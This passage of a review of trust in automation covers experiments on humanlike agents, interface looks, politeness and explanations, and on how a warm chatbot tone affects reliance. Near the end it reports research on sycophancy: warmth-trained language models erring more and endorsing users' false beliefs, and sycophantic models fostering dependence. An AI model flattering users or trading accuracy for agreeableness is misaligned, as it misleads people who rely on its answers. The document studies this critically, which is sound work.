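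The opposite prediction, that a humanlike system could lose trust faster than a plain one, is also plausible. *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, argues that people feel more betrayed by an AI's failure if they see the AI as able to act on its own. The two predictions may apply to different failures. People might forgive a humanlike agent for an honest mistake but resent it if it seems to work against their interests.

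A later replication found little sign that humanlike agents keep trust for longer. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. The decline in trust differed between agents, but there was little evidence that any agent resisted it. Every participant worked with all four agents, so people who had seen one get worse may have doubted the others more readily.

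Even if the original effect is real, whether it helps people depends on what the errors mean. Suppose that an aid which has usually been right makes several mistakes in a row. A wary user then accepts only 40% of its advice, while a forgiving user still accepts 80%. Neither can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, so each accepts both kinds at the same rate. Their appropriate decisions over the next 50 cases would be as follows:

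| What happened to the aid | Wary user (accepts 40%) | Forgiving user (accepts 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| It has broken down and is now right in 15 of 50 cases | 27 | 19 |
| It had a run of bad luck and is right in 45 of 50 cases | 21 | 37 |

Continuing to trust an aid after it makes errors helps the user if the errors were bad luck, but harms the user if the aid has become less reliable. In the experiments by de Visser and colleagues and in the replication, the advice did get worse, so continued trust looks more like a failure to learn than a benefit. It could still be an improvement if people stopped following the plain computer's advice while it was still worth following. To find out, researchers have to compare how often people accept the advice with the aid's actual reliability at each stage, since comparing agents shows only which one people lost trust in faster.

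An agent may not need to look human to keep trust after errors, and its behavior after an error may matter more than its appearance. When de Visser and colleagues gave their computer, avatar and human agents humanlike ways of repairing trust, the differences between the three largely disappeared.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-legged robot's facial and spoken responses to its own successes and failures with 30 people. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the participant was building. In the other, it counted the bricks left in a storage area. After a success, the robot displayed a glad face and briefly confirmed the success aloud. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance.

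Trust ratings rose after successes and fell sharply after failures. After the apology, people regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Part of this recovery might have happened without the apology, as the initial annoyance wore off. Researchers could test this with a robot that fails and says nothing. Older participants' ratings changed least, much as in the diabetes experiment, but 30 people are too few to say much about age.

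Naderi and colleagues found that most of the recovery in trust was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, as one would expect after an apology. Ratings of its competence also partly recovered, although the robot's sad face and request for another chance gave no evidence that it would count the bricks correctly next time.

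## Experiments on interface looks and ease of use

An interface can make a good impression without a face or voice. People may think better of a navigation system because its map is attractive, or of a car because its touchscreen responds at the first tap, even though neither feature affects how often the system is right.

An interface's looks are how attractive people find it, its perceived usability is how easy they think it is to use, and its actual usability is how quickly and accurately they can do things with it. These properties are easy to confuse. For example, customers might call a cash machine easy to use because its screen is attractive, even though its buttons stick and its menus are slow. Reliability is separate from all three, since a navigation system with an attractive, easy-to-use map can still send drivers the wrong way.

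Looks can raise trust through usability only if people infer both that an attractive interface is easy to use and that the automation behind an easy interface is competent. The best-known experiments test only the first inference.

### Beauty and perceived usability

Research on that first inference began with Kurosu and Kashimura in 1995. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* (Grishin and Gillan, 2019) reports that 26 people each arranged the same elements into a cash machine screen, and 252 people rated the results. Ratings of a layout's beauty correlated at 0.59 with ratings of how easy it looked to use. Most of the features that designers had included to make the machine easier to use were not closely related to how easy it looked.

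Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, let people use a simulated cash machine before they gave a final judgment. First, 132 engineering students in Israel rated nine layouts, each a different arrangement of the same objects, from 1 to 10 for beauty, ease of use and amount of information. Each student then did eleven tasks, such as checking a balance or withdrawing imaginary cash, with a layout they had rated high, medium or low for beauty. The researchers left out eight students who saw little difference between the layouts, so the results cover 124.

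For about half the students, the researchers made the machine harder to use. It paused for an extra nine seconds per task on average, some buttons failed on the first press, and one task had no shortcut. These students needed 37.5 seconds per task, while the others needed 23.5. The beauty of the layout did not affect speed or the number of mistakes.

Students who had used the machine with the most beautiful layouts rated it easier to use than the other students. This held after the researchers adjusted for how easy each student had expected it to be. The delays and faulty buttons did not significantly affect the ratings. Beauty and perceived usability correlated at 0.66 before use and 0.71 afterwards.

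Surprisingly, an extra 14 seconds per task didn't lower the ratings. The experiment's design may partly explain this, since each student used only one version and those with the slow machine had no fast one to compare it with. They might also have blamed the delays on a bank's network rather than the screen.

The experiment also did not fully separate beauty from apparent ease of use. Before using the layouts, students rated the beautiful ones about 7.3 on average for ease of use and the ugly ones about 3.6. Whatever made a layout look easy, such as the grouping of its buttons, may still have affected the later ratings, and adjusting for a single rating may not remove all of that influence.

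After using the system, students rated the looks of beautiful layouts lower than before and those of ugly layouts higher. Tractinsky and colleagues suggest that people adapt to a system they have to work with. A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. The researchers had picked layouts that each student had scored especially high or low, and a second score tends to be less extreme.

The experiment supports the first inference, from looks to ease of use, but doesn't test the second or show that beauty increases trust. The students rated beauty, ease, information and satisfaction, but nobody asked whether they trusted the machine. They also had little need for trust in Lee and See's sense, because they could not lose money and the machine gave no advice that might be wrong.

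### Looks and usability over repeated use

Later experiments cast doubt on the first inference as well. Grishin and Gillan describe an experiment by Tuch and colleagues (2012), who varied the looks and the usability of an online shop separately. Looks did not change how usable people thought the shop was before they used it, and Grishin and Gillan mention no effect afterwards. But people who struggled with the less usable versions became frustrated and then rated the shop as less beautiful. Usability therefore affected perceived beauty, the opposite of what Tractinsky and colleagues had found.

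Grishin and Gillan built four versions of a website for an imaginary medical practice, where patients could look up test results, check what they owed and book appointments. Two versions were attractive and two were plain, and within each pair one was easy to use and the other was hard. In preliminary tests, people rated the attractiveness of the attractive versions at an average of 5.26 out of 10 and the plain ones at 2.24.

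In the main experiment, 117 people each used one version on four consecutive days and rated it after every task. The hard-to-use versions got significantly lower usability ratings. Looks made no significant difference (p = 0.41) and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in usability ratings, compared with about 9% for actual usability. The researchers found no sign that looks affected the ratings on any day, though they had expected an effect on the first day that would then weaken.

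Even so, people who found their version more attractive tended to find it more usable. On the first day, the correlations between the two ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 across the four versions. Grishin and Gillan suggest that some people simply give high scores to everything. The same habit could have raised the correlations in the cash-machine experiment. Tractinsky and colleagues argue that it didn't, because ratings of the amount of information did not rise with ratings of beauty. But more information isn't necessarily better, so a generous rater had no reason to score the amount higher.

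The website experiment also shows that usability ratings may be a poor measure of whether people complete tasks correctly. Users of the hard versions completed only about 0.4 of the three tasks correctly per day, compared with about 1.3 for users of the easy versions. Usability ratings rose over the four days, but the number of correct answers did not. Because people got faster and nobody told them when they were on the wrong page, they may have felt they were mastering the site while still reading the wrong test result.

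### Attractive navigation systems that make mistakes

Weinstock, Oron-Gilad and Parmet (2012), in *The effect of system aesthetics on trust, cooperation, satisfaction and annoyance*, extended this question to automation by testing whether an attractive design reduces the trust lost through errors. In their crossed experiment, participants used an in-car navigation system that was right either 100% or 85% of the time and had either an attractive or an unattractive design.

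Errors lowered trust, satisfaction and people's sense that they and the system were cooperating, with both designs. Only for annoyance did the effect of errors depend on the design. Errors made the attractive system more annoying but made no difference for the plain one. The attractive design may have raised people's expectations, which made its mistakes more irritating, or the plain system may already have been so annoying that errors didn't add to it.

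The result could also be due to chance. With four independent ratings and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false interaction is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Weinstock and colleagues suggest that looks may affect trust in automated systems less than trust in websites, but say the idea needs more research.

In an earlier simulator experiment, looks did raise trust ratings. Barthou, Kemeny and colleagues (2010), in *Driver Trust and Reliance on a Navigation System*, gave 14 drivers two equally reliable navigation systems. One showed a realistic picture of the coming junction with a red arrow. The other showed the same arrow on a grey background, with lines for the roads. Both systems gave ten instructions that conflicted with the road signs, in the same order.

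Over the whole experiment, drivers rated their trust in the realistic system higher. The researchers had expected this system to lose less trust after its mistakes, but trust in both systems fell by a similar amount. Reliance on the two systems did not differ significantly either. It differed far more between drivers than between displays. One group of drivers followed the navigation system in 70% of the conflicts, and the other in only 14%.

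This fits the pattern that appearance changes what people say more than what they do, though 14 drivers are too few to rule out a modest effect on reliance. Of the drivers who mostly obeyed the system, five out of six followed the realistic display the wrong way into a one-way street. Barthou and colleagues treat this as a reason for further experiments and note that drivers in a simulator may not have felt any danger.

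The realistic picture also gave drivers more information about the junction. That may be a sensible reason to trust it more, since a driver who can match the picture to the view through the windscreen is less likely to take the wrong turning. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the extra trust came from looks alone.

### Ease of use as a sign of competence

The second inference, that automation with an easy interface is competent, is best tested with an interface unrelated to the automation's job. Frison (2020), in *The DAUX Framework*, tested this with 48 students in a driving simulator. The simulated car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to watch the road and step in if it failed. On a 120 km/h highway, the car came up behind twelve slower vehicles. For half of the students, it slowed down every time. For the others, it failed to detect three of the twelve,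 and they had to brake to avoid a crash.

While the car drove, students used a tablet to make calls, choose music and adjust the air conditioning. The tablet played no part in the driving. Each student made four short drives with four versions of the tablet, one for each combination of looks (attractive or ugly) and ease of use (easy or hard). On the hard versions, students had to press a button two to eight times before it worked.

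Frison measured trust and distrust as two separate ratings on seven-point scales:

| What differed | Trust: better version | Trust: worse version | Distrust: better version | Distrust: worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the car drove | 3.91 | 2.55 | 2.34 | 3.56 |
| How easy the tablet was to use | 3.40 | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| How attractive the tablet was | No significant difference | No significant difference | 2.81 | 3.09 |

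A tablet that was hard to use lowered trust in the car, and an ugly one raised distrust. Frison concludes that drivers wrongly let these features influence how secure they feel, and recommends that cars always show how well their automation is performing.

The car's driving performance changed trust by 1.36 points, four times as much as the tablet's usability did. The standardized effect sizes are much closer, at 0.28 for driving performance and 0.24 for usability. Each student tried both easy and hard tablets but only one standard of driving, so differences between students add noise only to the driving comparison. As with attractive agents, the ranking also depends on which versions of the driving and the tablet the researcher chose to compare.

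There are two reasons to doubt that the students were judging the automation by the tablet. First, Frison repeatedly told them to rate the vehicle as a single system, and a broken touchscreen does make a vehicle worse. Second, a tablet that needs eight presses keeps a driver's attention off the road in a car that the driver is supposed to supervise. The students' skin showed more signs of arousal with the hard-to-use tablets, which suggests that these made the drive more stressful. Students could therefore reasonably feel less secure with such a tablet even if the car drives equally well.

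Neither objection explains the effect of looks as easily, because an ugly tablet works as well as an attractive one. That effect is small and appeared only in the distrust ratings. A better test would measure trust in the car's driving and trust in its tablet separately.

Comparisons that change a whole interface at once are harder to interpret. In *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces*, Zieglmeier and Lehene (2021) used a literature review to design two dashboards showing who had accessed a person's data, one meant to elicit trust and the other to reduce it. The first had clearer text, consistent colours, a description of its functions and a choice of colour schemes, among other changes, while the second had illegible buttons. The researchers report that such measures can foster trust, but only twelve people took part, and all of them saw the better version first, which may have made the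 other seem worse by comparison.

Their review also includes an example of a cue that does not depend on competence. Software can make people feel more secure by displaying a message that it is encrypting their data. The message does not change what the program does with the data, and a careless developer can display it too.

### The layout and polish of AI output

Chatbots and AI search tools produce the text or charts that people see on the screen, so people may judge the accuracy of the output by how it is presented. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, varied the design of AI search results while keeping the models and their output the same. References and links can help people who open them and check the claims, but in this experiment their presence alone raised trust, even when they were not rigorous.

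The study kept the models the same, so it cannot establish its conclusion that interface design deserves as much weight as model reliability in debates about trust in AI. Only an experiment that varied both interface design and model reliability, in combination, could do that.

The way text appears on the screen can affect trust. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) compared AI writing tools that displayed text at different speeds and in different orders, including backwards and at random. People trusted the tools more when the text appeared from beginning to end. Few companies would release a tool that writes backwards, so the result mainly shows that people respond to a feature of the display that doesn't affect the quality of the finished text.

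A polished result can also make errors harder to notice. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of data visualization asked ChatGPT to make charts and then discussed the results in interviews. Eight participants trusted ChatGPT partly because its charts seemed clear, even when the charts had design flaws they hadn't recognized. Participants reported high trust and satisfaction, although their charts had an average of 2.4 flaws. When they did see a problem, they often couldn't fix it. For example, 11 of 16 attempts to remove clutter failed.

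The interviews had no comparison group with rougher-looking charts, so they can't show that clarity caused the trust. They do show why clarity is an imperfect guide to whether a chart deserves trust. Readers are right to prefer a clear chart, but it can still misrepresent the data. Only readers who know what a good chart requires can tell when it does, and they have less need to rely on first impressions.

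### Why websites and automation may differ

Much of the earlier evidence that looks affect trust comes from websites and online shops. Customers buying from an unfamiliar shop can't tell beforehand whether it will deliver, so the quality of its pages may be among the best evidence they have. Drivers using a navigation system, however, find out within minutes whether its directions work. If people treat looks as evidence, as one of the theories holds, looks should affect their trust less as they get better evidence.

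A simple calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that an attractive design makes users expect a system to be right 90% of the time, while a plain one leads them to expect 70%. Suppose also that they give this first impression as much weight as ten cases they have seen for themselves. After n cases with known results, of which k were right, their estimates are:

attractive: (9 + k) / (10 + n)

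plain: (7 + k) / (10 + n)

The gap between the two is 2 / (10 + n), whatever the system's real accuracy, so it starts at 20 percentage points. A customer who orders from a shop once a month still has a gap of about 9 points after a year. For a driver who passes 20 junctions on one trip, the gap falls to about 7 points by the end of the trip, and after 100 junctions it is less than 2. If a user never learns which cases were wrong, n stays at zero and the gap remains at 20 points.

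*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) comes close to testing whether design features change trust when reliability stays the same. The experiment added indicators to a chatbot's answers, such as labels giving its confidence or sources, and asked people to judge the answers before and after they learned which were correct. The labels made a small difference at first. Once people knew which answers were correct, the labels' effect largely disappeared, and correctness mattered most.

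Before people knew which answers were correct, they trusted the correct ones only 0.08 standard deviations more than the incorrect ones, and they could hardly tell the two apart by reading them. Confidence and source labels are only loosely comparable to an interface's looks, since they carry information that a colour scheme doesn't, but the result suggests that trust depends heavily on whether anyone reveals the errors.

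The simulator experiments fit the idea less well. Drivers in Barthou and colleagues' experiment preferred the realistic display overall, including after the mistakes, and Frison's students reacted to an ugly tablet even though they could see how the car was driving. Visible errors lowered trust but did not clearly remove the influence of design. However, the experiments were short, and some of the errors were ambiguous. For example, when the navigation system and a road sign pointed in different directions, the driver had no proof that the system was wrong.

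The difference between websites and automation may therefore depend less on the type of system than on how soon users discover its mistakes. Drivers notice at once when a car fails to brake. But users may never discover that a chatbot's plausible answer about a medicine is wrong, and a novice's flawed chart can go into a presentation without anyone noticing. Users of automation are then in much the same position as customers looking at an unfamiliar shop.

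## Experiments on politeness, timing and tone

A system can interrupt people or wait for them, praise or blame them, and sound warm or flat without any change in its accuracy. Researchers use "etiquette" to mean how far a machine observes such social norms. Guyton (2021) points out in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* that good etiquette means doing what suits the situation, which isn't always being nice. For example, a warning about an approaching train should be blunt.

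### Patient and impatient advice

Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tested 16 people, both pilots and non-pilots, on a flight simulator, in an experiment Guyton later tried to extend. The participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated aid monitored the engines and sent text messages about which readings to check for a possible fault. Its advice was correct for either 60% or 80% of faults.

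The patient version of the aid gave a five-second warning before each piece of advice. It stayed silent if the person was already checking the right reading, and it waited for them to finish one check before suggesting another. The impatient version gave no warning, told people to do things they were already doing, and urged the next check before they had finished the current one. Neither version had a face, a voice or a name.

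People diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable, and also when it was patient, at both levels of reliability. With a patient aid that was right 60% of the time, they did almost as well as with an impatient aid that was right 80% of the time. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. The aid's patience therefore made up for much of a large difference in reliability, which means that trust had poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

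However, an experiment with 16 people can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant gap between those two aids doesn't show that they were equally good. Parasuraman and Miller call their results preliminary because of the small sample. They also stress that people did best with an aid that was both reliable and polite, so politeness is no substitute for reliability.

The better diagnoses may have had little to do with trust. Someone who is flying, managing fuel and tracing an engine fault has little attention to spare, and a message that arrives halfway through a check is a distraction. The aid that didn't interrupt would have helped even people who distrusted it. People who diagnosed more faults may then have given the aid some of the credit, so that better performance led to trust rather than the reverse. Experiments on ease of use have the same problem.

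Parasuraman and Miller used a control group of four people to try to rule out interruption alone as the cause of the harm in their main experiment. This group received general reminders, such as not to forget the engines while flying, which either interrupted them or came later. Reliability still affected diagnosis and trust, but the timing of the reminders had no significant effect on either. They concluded that the harm came from rudeness, especially from nagging people to do what they were already doing.

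A test with four people can detect only very large effects, so it can't support that conclusion. People can also easily ignore a general reminder, but they have to read a message about a particular engine reading and compare it with what they are doing. A better control would use the same specific messages at the same bad moments, worded courteously for some people and curtly for others. A better experiment would also count how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice, because overall diagnosis scores don't show whether patience helped them tell the two apart.

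### Rude feedback and higher reliance

Guyton's experiment at Clemson University used a much larger sample and got nearly the opposite result. He recruited 208 students and analysed data from 204, who took part on their own computers. Some played a taxi dispatcher and others a battlefield commander. Both groups had ten seconds to find the closest pair on a map, either a taxi and a customer or a friendly and an enemy unit.

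An aid listed the possible pairs and was right either 80% or 60% of the time. One version listed them in random order, and the other ranked them from best to worst, so that people could pick the first. Each student completed 200 trials, in four blocks that covered every combination of reliability and list type.

Politeness varied only in the feedback after each choice. After a correct match, the polite feedback praised the student ("great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up"), while the rude feedback just confirmed the answer. After a mistake, the polite feedback apologized and encouraged the student, while the rude feedback blamed the student ("you are wrong, you cost the company the fare").

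| Measure | Polite feedback | Rude feedback | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% | Yes |
| Correct matches, battlefield task | 65.6% | 65.3% | No |
| Correct matches with the ranked list | 71.1% | 73.6% | Yes |
| Self-reported reliance on the ranked list (10 to 100) | 53.0 | 59.8 | Yes |
| Confidence in doing the task without the aid (10 to 100) | 66.7 | 62.8 | Yes |
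| Total trust score (sum of four ratings) | 223 | 223 | No |
| Perceived workload (sum of six ratings) | 352 | 369 | Yes |

The confidence ratings measure self-confidence, because people rated how well they could manage without the aid. Guyton nevertheless counts them as partial support for the idea that polite automation earns more trust. On this evidence, rudeness lowered people's self-confidence and increased their reliance on the aid, while their overall trust score stayed the same.

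*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*, an article that a Clemson laboratory announced on its blog, describes an experiment with the same design. It reports that bad etiquette can increase both reliance and automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid instead of checking for oneself. Performance improved with the most capable aid, which ranked the pairs and was right 80% of the time. This would be expected if rudeness made people accept more advice without making them better at spotting errors, because accepting more advice improves performance when the aid is usually right, as in the worked example with the friendlier face.

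The results of the two experiments may differ because the rudeness had different targets. The impatient engine aid interrupted people before they had decided, so they had reason to be annoyed with it. The Clemson feedback came after the decision and blamed the student. Students who kept reading that they had cost the company a fare may have started to doubt their own judgement and turned to the list. In Lee and See's account, reliance depends partly on self-confidence, so reliance can rise even when trust does not.

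There are other possible explanations. The rude version showed mistakes in red with exclamation marks, which made them harder to miss, and its confirmations of correct answers were shorter. The students may therefore have learned more from it. Guyton also suggests that rudeness kept people alert or made them want to beat the machine.

The students may well have been bored, because they did 200 similar trials at home for course credit. They were also supposed to click a button whenever a certain name appeared, and 156 of the 204 responded correctly less than 10% of the time. A rude message might make a bored student more alert but distract a busy person in a flight simulator. The battlefield results are consistent with this. Students considered that task more important, so they may already have been alert, and rudeness did not improve their accuracy.

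The Clemson results might also be weaker than they look. Guyton's tests treat a student's four blocks as separate observations, although blocks from the same person tend to be alike. This makes differences between the polite and rude groups seem more certain than they are. Even in the taxi task, etiquette explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

Guyton suggests that neutral or slightly rude messages could prevent overconfidence in new users who ought to rely on an aid. This seems risky because people who have lost confidence in their own judgement may follow the aid's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The rude version also made the work feel harder.

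### Claims about an aid's expertise

Designers and trainers can also influence trust through what they tell people about an aid. Spain and Madhavan (2009) studied etiquette alongside pedigree, an aid's stated background or expertise, in *The role of automation etiquette and pedigree in automation trust and dependence*. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) tested the effect of such claims on 41 students who searched simulated radar images for an enemy target.

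Each image appeared for one second, and an aid then gave its confidence that a target was present. The researchers told some students that the aid was highly advanced and had superior test scores, and told the others that it was obsolete and had scored poorly. The aid was equally accurate for both groups. Every student saw one set of clear images and one set of poor ones.

With clear images, describing the aid as an "expert" or a "novice" made no significant difference. With poor images, students with the "expert" were more willing to report a target when the aid's confidence was 50% or 75%. At 50% confidence, they reported a target in an average of 15.7 of 24 trials, compared with 12.8 for students with the "novice".

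The description did not help the students find the targets. Half of those 24 images contained one. Students with the "expert" wrongly reported a target in 68% of the empty images, and students with the "novice" did so in 58%. These figures and the totals imply that the two groups correctly reported about 63% and 49% of the real targets, respectively. The expert label therefore led to more "yes" answers whether or not there was a target, and neither group could tell images with a target from empty ones.

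This experiment also supports the idea, suggested by the work on appearance, that superficial cues affect reliance mainly when people can't easily judge the advice for themselves. The aid's supposed expertise influenced the students only when they couldn't see the images clearly.

### Warm and flattering chatbots

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it easy to vary tone because they can rewrite an answer in a different style and keep its facts. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this way. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot. Three of the six answers were wrong, whichever chatbot a person had.

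The neutral chatbot only answered the question. The warm one gave the same answer with emojis and emotional words, began with "Amazing question!" and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. People could also search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral, but found no comparable increase for correct answers. If that pattern is real, warmth makes people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more accepting in general. Suppose, for example, that users accept 80% of a neutral chatbot's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives a d' (a measure of how well they tell the two apart) of 0.84. If warmth raises acceptance of wrong answers to 60% and doesn't change acceptance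 of correct ones, d' falls to 0.59.

One possible reason is that people are easier to influence when they are unsure. A correct answer may agree with what they already know or find elsewhere, so tone has less effect. But the effect of tone can be statistically significant for wrong answers and not for correct ones even if the two effects don't differ reliably from each other. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose topics on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. This may be why visiting ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy, whereas consulting other AI sources did.

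Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Warmth seems to have affected whether people agreed with an answer more than whether they checked it.

A second experiment by the same three researchers found that warmth can make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should adopt a budget recommended by experts for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants made a decision, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant drew on the same prepared arguments, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and only some versions related their explanations to the person's work and hobbies.

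The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Adding either warmth or personal explanations made the assistant less persuasive, while adding both restored its persuasiveness. Neither feature detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

The scenario had no correct answer, so this experiment can't measure discrimination. It does show that a warm tone doesn't reliably increase reliance. Repeated praise may have seemed insincere, or people may have wanted arguments more than encouragement when they had to weigh one opinion against another. The reason for the different results is unclear because the experiments differ in many ways, including the model and the task.

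Flattery can also reduce trust. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied whether a language model paid compliments and whether it adapted its opinions to the user's. Compliments increased trust by making the model seem more like a social presence. Adapting its opinions also increased trust when the model paid no compliments, but when it did both, people found it less authentic and trusted it less. Only the compliments were a change in tone alone, because a model that changes its opinion is giving different advice.

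Less evidence exists on whether a chatbot's use of "I" affects trust. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, which lowered people's intention to trust it and their agreement with its answers. That result alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from the first person and how much from admitting doubt.

Voice is similarly hard to isolate. The experiments with the self-driving car Iris and the attractive quiz agents changed other features along with the voice. To measure the effect of voice alone, researchers could have a chatbot read the same answers, some of them wrong, aloud in several voices.

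### When warmth also changes accuracy

In these experiments, the researchers controlled what the chatbot told people. A company that trains its chatbot to be warmer may also change the content of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models: Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. They took real conversations with chatbots, had the replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned the models on them.

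The models then answered questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 points for general knowledge. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

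Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies, to check whether any extra training would do the same damage. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of the original models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. The warm training therefore seems to have reduced the models' tendency to contradict people more than it reduced their capability. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

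Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher gave such instructions to Llama-70b and Qwen-32b in an earlier version of the work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did after training. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the researchers fixed the first answer to each question, but people could then keep talking to a chatbot instructed to be warm. This is a possible weakness, because its later replies might have differed in more than tone.

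Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results don't show how warmth training affects trust. But warmth training could both make a chatbot wrong more often and make people accept more of its wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and warmth training raises this to 27. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that people accept 50% of wrong answers from a neutral chatbot and 60% from a warm one.

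| Version of the chatbot | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 |
| Warmer wording, same accuracy | 20 | 12 |
| Lower accuracy, same wording | 27 | 13.5 |
| Warmer wording and lower accuracy | 27 | 16.2 |

An experiment that changes only the wording would show the increase from 10 to 12, but releasing a warmth-trained model could cause the larger increase, from 10 to about 16.

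Some studies of trust have compared models that differed in content as well as tone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked either to sycophantic models, which readily validated what users thought or did, or to non-sycophantic ones. People rated the sycophantic models higher on capability and moral integrity. They may have liked the tone, or they may equally have liked hearing that they were right. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

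## Experiments on explanations and feedback

Unlike a warm tone, explanations and feedback might help users tell whether an answer is right. Designers can explain how a system works and why it sometimes fails, or give the reasons for a particular answer. They can also report how often the system has been right so far, or link to an answer's sources. But people may find an explanation reassuring even if it doesn't help them judge the answer.

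### Why a system makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

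The explanation therefore reduced undertrust in good aids but could also cause overtrust, much like the friendlier face in the worked example. It may have led students to excuse the aid's errors, because those who expected some errors had less reason to see an error as a sign of a bad aid.

The Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model implies that knowing why an aid makes errors helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones only if they can see when that reason applies. For example, users who know that an aid often mistakes tree shadows for soldiers could check the slides with heavy shadows. If they knew only that image recognition is difficult, they could excuse any error but would not be able to predict which slides the aid would get wrong.

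Kraus and colleagues tested a similar explanation in a driving simulator. In their second experiment, 47 people played a game on a tablet while an automated car drove and overtook on a motorway. For 23 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive. Some participants had learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop. They had also experienced such a malfunction during practice. The others knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

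On a seven-point scale, trust among people who had not learned about possible malfunctions fell from 5.60 to 5.13 after the malfunction and recovered to 5.55 by the next measurement. Among the informed people, it hardly changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then 5.83. The information did not significantly lower trust before the drive.

Kraus and colleagues conclude that advance information can prevent a temporary loss of trust. However, these two groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested for a dip in each group separately, which doesn't show that the dips differed. Practice with a malfunction may have mattered more than the explanation. By the end of the drive, the groups' ratings were almost the same (5.96 and 5.90), so any benefit was brief.

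The experiment measured only ratings, so it can't show whether informed drivers paid more attention near white trucks. It also left out requests for the driver to take over, which had lowered trust in the researchers' first experiment, so it didn't test whether advance information would also soften that loss.

### How much to reveal about a method

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied an online course in which students graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades because some students graded more harshly or less accurately than others. Kizilcec randomly varied how much 103 students were told about this process when they received their grades.

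The first group saw only the final grade. The second also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for bias and accuracy. The third read the same explanation and saw the original grades their peers had given and how the algorithm had adjusted them. Everyone then answered four questions, and Kizilcec combined the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The table shows learners separately if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

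| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation of the method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the process less, except when they read the explanation without seeing the original grades. Kizilcec connects this with procedural justice, the idea that people accept a bad outcome more easily if they think the procedure was fair. Seeing the original grades may have confused learners or turned their attention back to the bad outcome.

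Students had reacted similarly in the university class that inspired the experiment. They felt better when the instructor promised to correct for harsh graders, but became upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades.

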